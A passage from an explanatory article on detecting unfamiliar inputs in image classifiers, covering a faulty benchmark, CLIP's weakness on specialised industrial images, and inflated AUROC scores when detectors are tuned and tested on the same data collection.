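The fall in accuracy matters because operators often want a system to cope with change. A car should still recognise a pedestrian in snow, not just report that the picture is unusual. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether the system should cope with changes or flag them. For detecting new classes, they think that training on many classes in advance is useful but does not remove the underlying problem. The usefulness of such training agrees with Dietterich and Guyer's result.

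### Results in 2026

*Decodable but Not Detectable (2026)* partly supports the critique, because it also found a large gap between ordinary detectors and one with access to the unfamiliar data. But it traced some bad results to a faulty test. A widely used benchmark had included one of the training classes among its "unfamiliar" pictures. The detector correctly treated that class as familiar and scored an AUROC of 0.326. With the fault corrected, it scored 0.911.

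Broadly trained models can still miss unfamiliar images in specialised uses. *ICONIC-444 (2026)* presents 3.1 million industrial images and tests three detection methods that use the image encoder CLIP. On a task with almonds, CLIP did poorly at both classifying familiar images and detecting unfamiliar ones. The paper concludes that such models will fail on specialised images that their training did not cover. A factory that sorts almonds therefore can't assume that a general-purpose model will detect a new defect.

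High scores can also mislead. Researchers set some detectors' parameters using examples of unfamiliar pictures, then test the detectors on other pictures from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, repeated such tests with a collection the detector had never seen. The table shows AUROC for a detector with no such fitting and for one fitted to all of the network's final features.

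| | ImageNet models | CIFAR-100 models |
|---|---|---|
| No fitting | 0.891 | 0.808 |
| Fitted, tested on the same collection | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Fitted, tested on a new collection | 0.917 | 0.747 |

For the ImageNet models, about three quarters of the gain disappeared. For the CIFAR-100 models, which classify small pictures into 100 classes, the fitted detector did worse than the unfitted one on a new collection. It had learned to recognise a particular collection rather than unfamiliar pictures in general. Using one standard collection to choose a single setting did not inflate the results in this way.

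A warehouse that buys a detector for unfamiliar objects should ask which objects the supplier used to set it up, and then test it with different ones. If the supplier used animals, staff could carry a ladder past the camera, first with no forklift nearby and then beside one.
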